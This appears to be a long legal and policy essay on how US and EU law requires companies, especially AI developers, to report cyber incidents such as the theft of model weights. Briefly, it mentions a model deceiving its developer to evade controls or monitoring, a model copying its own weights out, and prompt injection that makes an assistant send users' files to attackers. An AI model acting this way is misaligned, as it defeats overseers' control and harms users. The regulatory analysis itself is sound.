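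Researchers measured how long, repetitive and specific each company's description was. Larger companies, those with better auditors and those facing more cybersecurity and litigation risk wrote differently from the rest, and companies' descriptions also resembled those of their peers. But it made no difference whether a company was a technology firm, had known weaknesses in its IT systems or had suffered an incident before, though one would expect these factors to matter if the descriptions reflected each company's real situation.

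The study also found very little reaction from investors. Share prices hardly moved, analysts asked little about the new sections, and few people downloaded the reports because of them. The descriptions may contain nothing useful, or investors may have already learned the important things from Form 8-K filings. Haapamäki and Sihvonen do not rule out either explanation. They also point out that a company may sensibly keep its description vague to avoid helping attackers, so vagueness does not prove that its security is bad.

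The study quotes AT&T's description, which covers typical subjects: the audit committee's oversight of security, the head of information security and a large team of trained professionals. A company could have all of these and still have poor defenses.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. According to Intelligize's *When “We’ll Lock It Up” Stops Working*, cybersecurity descriptions in that group average about 980 words, and 78% of the companies identify a chief information security officer. At that length, a company such as Amazon has to cover its shops, warehouses, cloud servers and AI models together. Readers are unlikely to learn who can copy its model weights or how quickly it would notice any copying, and the rule does not entitle them to that information.

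### SolarWinds and the cases that followed

The SEC brought its most ambitious cybersecurity case under the older rules. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds and used by many companies and government agencies. The SEC sued SolarWinds on October 30, 2023, three months after adopting Item 1.05. It accused the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, of deliberately lying about SolarWinds' security practices and risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, the agency had never before sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident.

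Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. The SEC had argued that weak cybersecurity violated a law requiring public companies to maintain internal accounting controls. The judge held that the law concerned accurate financial records, not the security of computer networks. According to a summary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, he also found that the reports SolarWinds filed in December 2020, just after the attack became public, were not misleading.

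The judge let one part of the case proceed, the SEC's claim that SolarWinds and Brown had committed fraud because the "Security Statement" on the company's website described practices the company did not follow.

The court in the SolarWinds case rejected the SEC's accounting argument, which might have let the agency punish a public company for guarding its model weights badly even if the company had told investors nothing false. Securities law therefore still mostly governs what companies tell people. But an AI developer that advertises strong protection for its weights and does not provide it could face the same kind of fraud claim that survived against SolarWinds. Private labs also publish such promises, and the antifraud rule applies to those labs when they sell shares.

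In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies that had themselves been victims of the SolarWinds attack. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000 (the last two amounts also appear in RiskTemplate's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* (2026), a compliance guide). None of them admitted or denied the findings. The SEC accused each of playing down what had happened:

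- Unisys described the risk of an attack as hypothetical although it knew that hackers had already taken gigabytes of its data.
- Avaya disclosed that the hackers had read a limited number of emails, but not that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage.
- Check Point described the intrusion only in generic terms.
- Mimecast disclosed that the hackers had taken some source code, but not what kind of code it was, and it did not disclose how many encrypted passwords they had accessed.

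Mimecast's case is the closest to the theft of a model. If a developer lost the weights of its best model but disclosed only the loss of "some research files", it would be making the same mistake on a larger scale.

Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda dissented, as they had from the rule itself. According to Debevoise, they issued a joint statement criticizing the agency's aggressive approach and questioning how useful Item 1.05 disclosures were. They had reason to worry that such penalties would make other companies report every detail to protect themselves, which would help neither investors nor security teams. Their criticism is weaker for Unisys, which had described an event that had already happened as only a possibility. SEC staff had told companies in 2011 not to do this.

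In December 2024 the bank holding company Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle a simpler case. It had reported on January 25, 2021 that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information, but according to the SEC, it had learned the day before that hackers had taken customers' Social Security numbers and account details. Flagstar corrected the report two weeks later, after notifying the customers. The responsible managers had received regular updates about the attack, but the SEC also faulted Flagstar for having no guidance on how to judge whether an incident was material or who should decide.

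The two sides in the SolarWinds case told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On November 20, 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims in return only for a promise that SolarWinds and Brown would not sue the government over the case, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In its notice, SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency called the decision an exercise of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

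By the time of the dismissal, the SEC had a new chair, Paul Atkins, who took office in April 2025, and both commissioners who had voted against the disclosure rule were still in office. It is reasonable to read the dismissal as a sign that the agency had lost interest in cases like this one, though Winston & Strawn, a law firm, noted that enforcement actions under the new leadership were too few to show a clear pattern.

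All of these cases concerned statements that companies made before Item 1.05 existed. As of May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The site's forecast that one was probable in 2026 or 2027 was based partly on the SolarWinds suit and left out the fact that the SEC had dropped it. For now, a company that wrongly decides a stolen model is immaterial probably faces more risk from its own shareholders than from the SEC, because shareholders can sue for fraud if the company misled them and the share price falls when the truth comes out.

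## Europe adds reporting duties for networks, products and AI models, 2022 to 2026

Three laws that the European Union adopted between 2022 and 2024 impose reporting duties based on what a company does in the EU, such as running important services, selling digital products or offering powerful AI models. Unlike the SEC's disclosure rule, they apply whether or not the company's shares are listed. They also cover companies with head offices outside the EU, including those in California. The reports go to government bodies, which mostly keep them confidential.

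### NIS2 and important services

NIS2, a directive on network and information security from December 2022, mainly covers medium-sized and large organizations in listed sectors such as electricity, banking, hospitals and cloud computing. They must report significant incidents, which include events that have caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to other people, according to an infographic from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company therefore can't wait to see whether stolen files do any harm before deciding whether to report.

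The reports come in stages. The text of the directive on Springlex (2022), a website that hosts EU legislation, requires:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, stating where applicable whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected;
- a notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact and any available *indicators of compromise* (traces of the attack, such as internet addresses the intruder used, that other organizations can look for in their own systems);
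- a final report within one month of that notification.

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead, then submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident, according to *Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules. The reports go to a national authority or the country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Where possible, that body should reply to the early warning within 24 hours with initial feedback and, if the company wants it, guidance.

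This fits Healey's test of matching each deadline to a purpose, since the analysis can wait a month.

### Is an AI developer a cloud provider?

NIS2 does not list AI development among the activities it covers, so Anthropic must report a hack under it only if the company also carries out a listed activity.

Cloud computing is the category in the directive most likely to cover AI labs. The directive defines a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand access to a scalable, shared pool of computing resources, and its preamble includes software that people use over the internet. A lab that sells access to its model runs a large pool of chips, shares it among customers and charges by use. But the customers buy answers and cannot administer the chips. Lawmakers also listed search engines and social networks separately, which they would have had little reason to do if every online program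 were a cloud service. A service that lets businesses run a model on demand probably qualifies, but it is less clear that a free chatbot does.

The list also includes data center providers. AI labs are building data centers, but the preamble excludes those that a company runs for its own purposes, so a lab would be covered only if it rented out space or machines.

NIS2 could also reach AI developers in two less obvious ways. It covers research organizations whose main goal is applied research for commercial use. That description fits an AI lab fairly well, although a company with billions in subscription revenue could argue that its main goal is now to sell a service. NIS2 also covers search engines, which could include the many chatbots that search the web.

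Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing in the ordinary sense, so covering them requires no inventive reading of the term. But the duty falls on a particular legal entity, not the whole corporate group. If intruders copied a model from a separate research subsidiary, the cloud company might argue that it had no duty to report the incident.

In October 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a regulation that defines significant incidents for cloud companies, data centers and some other digital businesses. These include any incident that has caused, or could cause, the theft of the company's trade secrets. The weights of a closed model easily qualify as trade secrets, since they are secret, guarded, and valuable because they are secret. A lab that counts as a cloud provider must therefore report stolen weights within 24 hours, even if no customer notices anything.

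The reporting duty doesn't depend on the company's size. Tolland, the large fictional technology group, would have to report a stolen model whether or not the theft was material.

### Which country hears from an American lab

A cloud company reports to the member state where it has its *main establishment*, meaning the country where it mostly makes its cybersecurity decisions. An American lab probably makes those in San Francisco. In that case, its main establishment is in the member state where it carries out its security operations or, failing that, where it has the EU office with the most employees. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have Irish subsidiaries, that is probably Ireland. It could change if a lab's Paris or Munich office outgrew its Dublin one.

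The GDPR uses a different test to choose a company's lead regulator, so one lab could in principle answer to regulators in two countries for the same hack. A lab with no office in the EU must appoint a representative in a country where it offers its services, and reports there. If it doesn't appoint one, any country where it has customers can take action against it, much as the Italian data protection regulator did against OpenAI over the ChatGPT bug.

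A directive also takes effect only through national laws, which countries had to pass by October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 countries, including Ireland, that had not fully done so. Until a country passes such a law, its authorities cannot enforce the deadlines against a lab.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and AI applications

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers products rather than services. As a regulation, it applies directly, without national laws. It entered into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's page *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duties cover products already on sale as well as new ones.

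Manufacturers must report any *actively exploited vulnerability*, a flaw in the product that attackers are already using. They must also report any *severe incident*, which harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems.

For both vulnerabilities and severe incidents, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, the same first two deadlines as in NIS2, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. For a severe incident, the manufacturer has a month from the 72-hour notification, according to a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

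The manufacturer files each report on one website, the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as operational since September 11. The report goes to ENISA and one national CSIRT at the same time. The CSIRT normally forwards it to CSIRTs in other countries where the product is sold, but rules from December 2025 allow it to delay doing so. Delay is sensible when a flaw is still unrepaired, because each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak.

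Whether an AI developer has a "product" depends on how people use its model. *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*, a guide by the security company Bright Defense, lists software, hardware and *remote data processing solutions* as products. Remote data processing solutions are servers that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

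| How the developer offers the model | Is it a product under the CRA? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot app for phones or computers | Yes, and the servers that run the model behind it are probably part of the product |
| A coding assistant that customers install | Yes |
| A chatbot that people use only through a website | Probably not |
| Access for other companies' programs over the internet | Probably not |
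| A model whose weights customers download | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the CRA covers a downloadable model, because the law defines software as computer code and a model's weights are numbers. But developers usually supply the weights with code to run them, and that package looks much more like a product. Free and open-source software is mostly exempt unless the supplier offers it commercially. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organizations that support open-source projects, which the law calls stewards, must also report, only to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

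Most large chatbots have both an app and a website that run on the same model, so in practice the CRA covers many of the systems a developer uses to serve its customers. It is well suited to attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document so that an AI assistant reading it sends the user's files to the attacker. If criminals are using such a flaw in an installed assistant, the developer should report it within 24 hours. The case for reporting is weaker when a trick only gets a chatbot to give a dangerous answer, because the product's own security may be intact.

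The CRA covers the theft of model weights only in some circumstances. The developer should report the incident if the intruder could have altered the model on the servers behind the app, because that could have harmed the product's functions. The CRA probably does not apply if the intruder copied the weights from a research cluster with no connection to customers, because the app is as secure as before.

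The CRA's fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue do not apply until December 2027. A developer that misses a reporting deadline before then is breaking the law but probably cannot be fined under it.

### Article 55 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws written with AI developers in mind. Article 55 applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

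Since August 2, 2025, providers of such models have had to test them, reduce their risks, protect them and their physical infrastructure against attack, and report *serious incidents* "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An American lab therefore does not need to work out which country is responsible for it before reporting.

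Article 55 gives no number of days. The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which it published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies that follow it a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, sets these deadlines for a first report:

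| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the developer learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

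A developer must also report if it suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood". The first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

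Some of these reporting requirements are a poor fit for the theft of a model's weights. For example, the analysis of causes has to describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them, but if someone copied the weights using a stolen password, no outputs led to the incident. The same item also covers failures of the developer's protective measures, which is what the AI Office would want to know about after a theft.

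### Does a theft count before anyone is hurt?

The Code's glossary defines the *exfiltration* of weights as access to them, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor". This definition therefore covers a foreign spy, a disloyal engineer and a model that copies itself. Unlike California's law, it applies even if the theft has hurt nobody.

The Act itself is less clear, because its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code's drafters added. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that copying a file has not yet harmed anyone, so it need not report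 the incident until somebody uses the copy to do damage.

The AI Office could reply that the theft of a trade secret worth billions is serious harm to property. This argument is reasonable but may not succeed, because the Act's definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a thief can copy a file without the system doing anything unusual. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. A company that has signed the Code would still find it embarrassing to rely on this ambiguity, since it specifically promised to report stolen weights.

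The rules also may not cover some unreleased models. The Act covers models on the EU market, but a thief might prefer a stronger model that a lab is still testing. The Code's commitments cover a model's whole life, including development before release. However, if the lab never offers that model in Europe, it could argue that neither the Act nor the Code applies.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

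By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with Article 55 although it refused to sign the code of practice. It has to show compliance by other means and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it has not specifically promised to report stolen model weights within five days.

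The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Halden, the invented AI developer with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $60 million. News that a competitor has its model would probably hurt Halden more than the fine, so the fine alone may not persuade executives to report a theft they think they can keep secret.

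A developer might also fear that its report will be used against it, since the theft of a model is some evidence that the developer did not protect it adequately. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal wrote in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remained to be seen whether this would hold in practice. Companies have some reason to worry, since the Italian regulator early on treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission.

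The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter had doubts about the Commission's capacity. In a statement published with the chapter, they recommended that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which the Commission opened in November 2025. Employees who think a lab is hiding a theft, as some at OpenAI might have in 2023, can now use that channel to report it to the Commission.

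### A theft in the autumn of 2026

Suppose that in November 2026 Halden confirms that an intruder copied the weights of its main model from a server in Virginia. The intruder took no user data and could not have changed the model that customers use. Halden sells the model to European businesses through an online service and to consumers through an app. Its largest EU office is in Dublin, it has signed the Code, and Ireland has written NIS2 into national law.

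| Days after Halden confirms the theft | Who learns of it | What Halden sends | Why Halden might not have to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Irish CSIRT | A warning that it suspects a crime with possible effects in other countries | It may not count as a cloud provider |
| 3 | The Irish CSIRT | A first assessment and the traces the intruder left | Same reason |
| 5 | The AI Office | The dates, the chain of events, the model involved and Halden's response | The Act's own definition may not cover a theft that has hurt nobody |
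| 30 | Nobody new | Nothing yet; the final NIS2 report and the first update to the AI Office are both due around day 33 | |

The Irish team may pass the warning to other affected countries and to ENISA. If the intruder could also have tampered with the servers behind the app, the CRA would require reports to the Irish CSIRT and ENISA on days 1 and 3. If the intruder took European users' chats, Halden would normally have to notify the Irish data protection regulator by day 3, and the users as well if the risk to them was high.

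At the other extreme, if Halden were not a cloud provider and had never signed the Code, it could plausibly argue that no European law requires it to tell anyone about the weights.

A company that files several reports about one hack also risks contradicting itself. In *Four clocks, one incident* (2026), an article about medical technology companies, Chatzitheodorou warns that the first filing may become the official record, and that authorities may judge every later filing against it. If a developer writes on day 1 that the intruder probably reached only email, and on day 5 that the model weights were stolen, it may have to explain the difference to two authorities. Its early reports should say which findings are still uncertain.

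The public would probably learn nothing about Halden's theft in the first 30 days. NCSC Ireland's *NIS 2 Incident Notification* explains that under NIS2 an authority may, but need not, inform the public or require the company to do so when this is in the public interest. Where appropriate, the company must also tell customers about incidents that affect its services, but a service keeps running normally when a file is copied. National authorities send ENISA a summary of anonymized, combined data every three months, so the theft would be counted there as one more incident in a total.

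The AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to publish summaries of their incident reports.

Secrecy makes sense on day 5, when investigators may still be tracking the thief, but none of the three laws sets a date by which it must end. A European report about stolen weights could stay confidential indefinitely, while the SEC's national-security delay is limited to a set number of days. If Halden is a public company, Europeans will most likely learn of the theft from its SEC filing. If it is private, they may not find out until someone tells a newspaper, as happened after the intrusion into OpenAI's employee forum.

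### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the rules on incident reports. Companies would have filed reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws through a single EU website, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. A CRA report on a severe incident could also have satisfied NIS2 if it contained the necessary information.

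The same proposal would have loosened the GDPR by giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator of a breach, and by requiring notification only if the risk to people was high. If that threshold had applied to the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, and if OpenAI was right that the risk was not high, the company would not have had to notify any data protection regulator. The public might then never have seen the dates and figures in the Italian decision.

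The higher threshold matters much more than the extra day. After three days of investigation, a company usually has some idea of what happened, and the GDPR already lets it add details later. Under the higher threshold, companies would no longer report smaller breaches to regulators, including repeated ones at the same company. But regulators would have more time for serious cases, and companies would spend less effort on reports that nobody acts on.

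EU governments, which negotiate legislation in the Council of the EU, agreed their own version on October 21, 2026. They rejected the single website. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that each country would instead have its own entry point, and the EU would provide only an information page. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that governments wanted portals suited to their different national laws. An earlier Council working paper described the information page as a website run by ENISA that would tell companies when, where and how to report, while member states remained the only direct recipients of reports.

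National portals would be more useful to a company with one main office in Europe, which would mostly deal with one portal, than to a company that must report in several countries. The Council kept the 96-hour deadline and wants to change which breaches companies must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

Neither version would help Halden much. It would still report stolen weights separately to the AI Office, because the AI Act is not among the laws that Conventus Law lists for the single website.

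The Commission also proposed changes to the AI Act in a separate part of the package, which moved faster. The European Parliament approved that part in June 2026, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The changes to data protection and incident reporting have stalled in Parliament, which must agree on a position before negotiations with the Council can start. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) found Parliament's political groups still far apart in October. In December, Parliament paused its own talks because its largest group, the center-right EPP, was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish employers' organization that wants the simplification to go further. For now, the 72-hour deadline and the requirement to file separate reports remain in force.

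## The United States builds confidential reporting to government, 2022 to 2026

The United States has also turned to confidential reports to government, though more slowly than Europe. Congress required them from critical infrastructure companies in 2022, but the requirement had still not taken effect in December 2026. A 2023 executive order required AI developers to tell the federal government how they protected their model weights, but the order lasted less than 15 months. That left California's SB 53 as the only American incident-reporting law in force written for AI developers.

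### CIRCIA's deadlines

Until 2022, the federal government mostly relied on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. The SolarWinds hack and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown raised doubts about that approach, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

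CIRCIA gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes the incident has happened, so it cannot delay the deadline by waiting for a committee to meet, as it sometimes can under the SEC's rule. Halden, the hypothetical AI developer, discovered an intruder on March 16 and confirmed on March 19 that its model had been taken. If CIRCIA had been in force, Halden's report to CISA would have been due between March 19 and March 22, at least eight days before its Form 8-K.

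CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 defined a substantial incident as one with any of four effects: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems, a serious effect on the safety of its operations, a disruption of its business, or unauthorized access through a hacked supplier such as a cloud provider. The theft of a copy of a developer's most valuable file would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if nobody was hurt and the theft was not material to investors.

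### Would an AI lab have to report to CISA?

Congress left CISA to decide which companies CIRCIA covers. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), the proposed rule covers any organization in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceeds the federal size limits for a small business. It also covers certain groups regardless of size, including hospitals, communications providers and some defense contractors. Frank Balonis, a security executive at the software company Kiteworks, told Poireault that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply.

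The 16 sectors include information technology but not AI. CISA described the information technology sector broadly enough to include companies that supply software and computing services, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Both companies also far exceed the small-business limit, which for software publishers was $47 million in yearly revenue in 2024. They might qualify in the other way too, because the proposal lists companies that supply information technology to the federal government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in 2025.

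Under the proposal, a leading AI lab would almost certainly have to report a stolen model to CISA, whether or not it was publicly traded. The final rule could be narrower. According to Mascellino, many comments on the proposal asked for a smaller scope, less work and a closer fit with other federal rules. If CISA dropped the size test, a lab with no government customers might not have to report.

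Some labs may already have a narrower reporting duty under defense contracts. Poireault reports that 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors must report cyber incidents to the Defense Department under a standard clause. The clause covers certain defense information and the systems that hold it, so it would seldom apply to the weights of a commercial model.

### What happens to a CIRCIA report

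The public cannot obtain CIRCIA reports through the Freedom of Information Act, and the government cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions unless the company waives that protection. Balonis pointed out that the protection covers the report but not the incident. If a former employee told a regulator about a theft from a lab, for instance, the regulator could still investigate the lab's security.

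If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information, which then does not get the same protection as a report. CISA can also refer the company to the Justice Department or, if it is a federal contractor, to the officials who decide whether it may keep bidding for government work. This design is sensible because it gives a lab that has lost its model weights a reason to report on time. The proposed rule would also require the lab to keep logs, messages and other evidence for two years.

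The law requires CISA to publish combined, anonymous findings from the reports every quarter. Readers might learn that thefts from technology companies were rising, but not that one of them had lost a frontier model.

### A rule four years in the making

None of this applies yet. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, then missed a May 2026 target and set another for September. SC Media attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

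CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The law firm Wiley described the review as companies' last chance to argue for changes, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still pending on November 10. A rule this costly normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so companies will not have to report before January 2027.

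For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. An AI lab can report voluntarily, and a separate program can protect its submission from disclosure. OpenAI's executives could have reported the forum intrusion to CISA and the FBI in 2023 if they had wanted the government's help.

### Executive order 14110

Under CIRCIA, the government would learn of a theft after it happened. Executive order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required AI developers to explain in advance how they were trying to prevent one. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

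The order applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations of training, with a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to keep the Commerce Department informed about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
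- who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- the results of tests in which people had tried to make the models behave dangerously.

The order imposed the same duties on private labs and public companies. Its provision on weights was more specific than anything in the SEC's Item 106, but the order did not explicitly require anyone to report a theft. An official could have argued that a theft had to be reported because it changed who possessed the weights. Nobody seems to have tested this argument.

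In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement on January 20, 2025, and the proposed rule never became final. The government did not publish the companies' reports, so it is hard to tell how much the government learned from them or whether any lab improved its security because of them.

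### Who must comply with SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safeguards before training their models. He then convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The narrower SB 53, which its sponsors based on that report, became law on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

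The law defines two tiers of developer, according to its text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so some models that fall under Article 55 of the AI Act do not fall under SB 53.

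It makes no difference whether a developer's shares are listed. OpenAI had the same duties as Google throughout 2026.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large ones. If a startup with $100 million in revenue trained a frontier model and hid an incident, it would be breaking the law, but the state could not fine it under this provision.

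### A published account of how the weights are protected

A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how it handles ten subjects, most of them about catastrophic risk. One is its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. Another is how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

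The meaning of "unreleased" could be disputed. A company that sells access to a model over the internet has released the model but keeps the weights on its servers. The natural reading is that the framework must cover those weights, because "unreleased" describes the weights, not the product. A lawyer who wanted to disclose less could argue that the word means only models still in development, but that reading would exclude most of the models customers use, and lawmakers had no obvious reason to want that.

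SB 53 sets no security standard, so a developer could comply by publishing a framework with weak protections and following it. The developer may also redact passages to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 is stronger than Item 106 because it requires a developer to follow the framework it has published. If a developer's framework says that two people must approve any copying of model weights, and the developer then lets one engineer copy them alone, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general would not have to argue that a false statement had deceived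 investors, as the SEC had to in the SolarWinds case.

All this gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company that weakened its promises would still have to do so publicly.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

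SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

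The first item's condition about death or injury applies to access, modification and exfiltration, because all three share one object, the weights, and one closing clause. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has nothing to report under this item until someone is injured or killed, however capable the model is.

The bill's history confirms that lawmakers intended this limit. In July 2025 the item covered any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights, with no mention of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By September lawmakers had added the words about death and bodily injury. The committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. One limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others cut the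 maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

There was a reasonable case for some limit. Under the July wording, a developer might have had to report that an employee had opened a folder of weights with incorrectly set permissions. Dozens of such reports would have made a serious incident harder to notice. But lawmakers could have excluded trivial access while still covering theft, for example by requiring a report whenever weights left the company's control.

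A theft alone would probably not count as one of the other kinds of incident. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. When a person steals a model, the model has done none of these things. The developer's own loss would do little to meet the property damage threshold, because the law does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

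On a strict reading, a stolen model becomes reportable only after it has contributed to a death, an injury or a very large disaster. For example, if the thief's copy carried out an unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property, that would be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk even if nobody was injured.

A model that deceived its developer to copy its own weights to an outside server could be reportable at once, because the fourth item does not require harm. California might therefore learn of that copying sooner than it would learn of a foreign spy stealing the same weights.

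### Fifteen days, or one

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident, and the theft of a model does not count as one until somebody has been hurt. If Halden learned that an extremist group had its stolen weights and was planning to use them to make a pathogen, the text of SB 53 would not require it to warn anyone. Most executives would surely call the FBI anyway, and keeping quiet could expose the company to lawsuits.

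"Discovering" is also difficult in these cases. A developer can see how customers use the model on its own servers, but it gets no records from a stolen copy running elsewhere. Halden might not learn that someone had used its model in an attack unless investigators recovered the files and recognized them.

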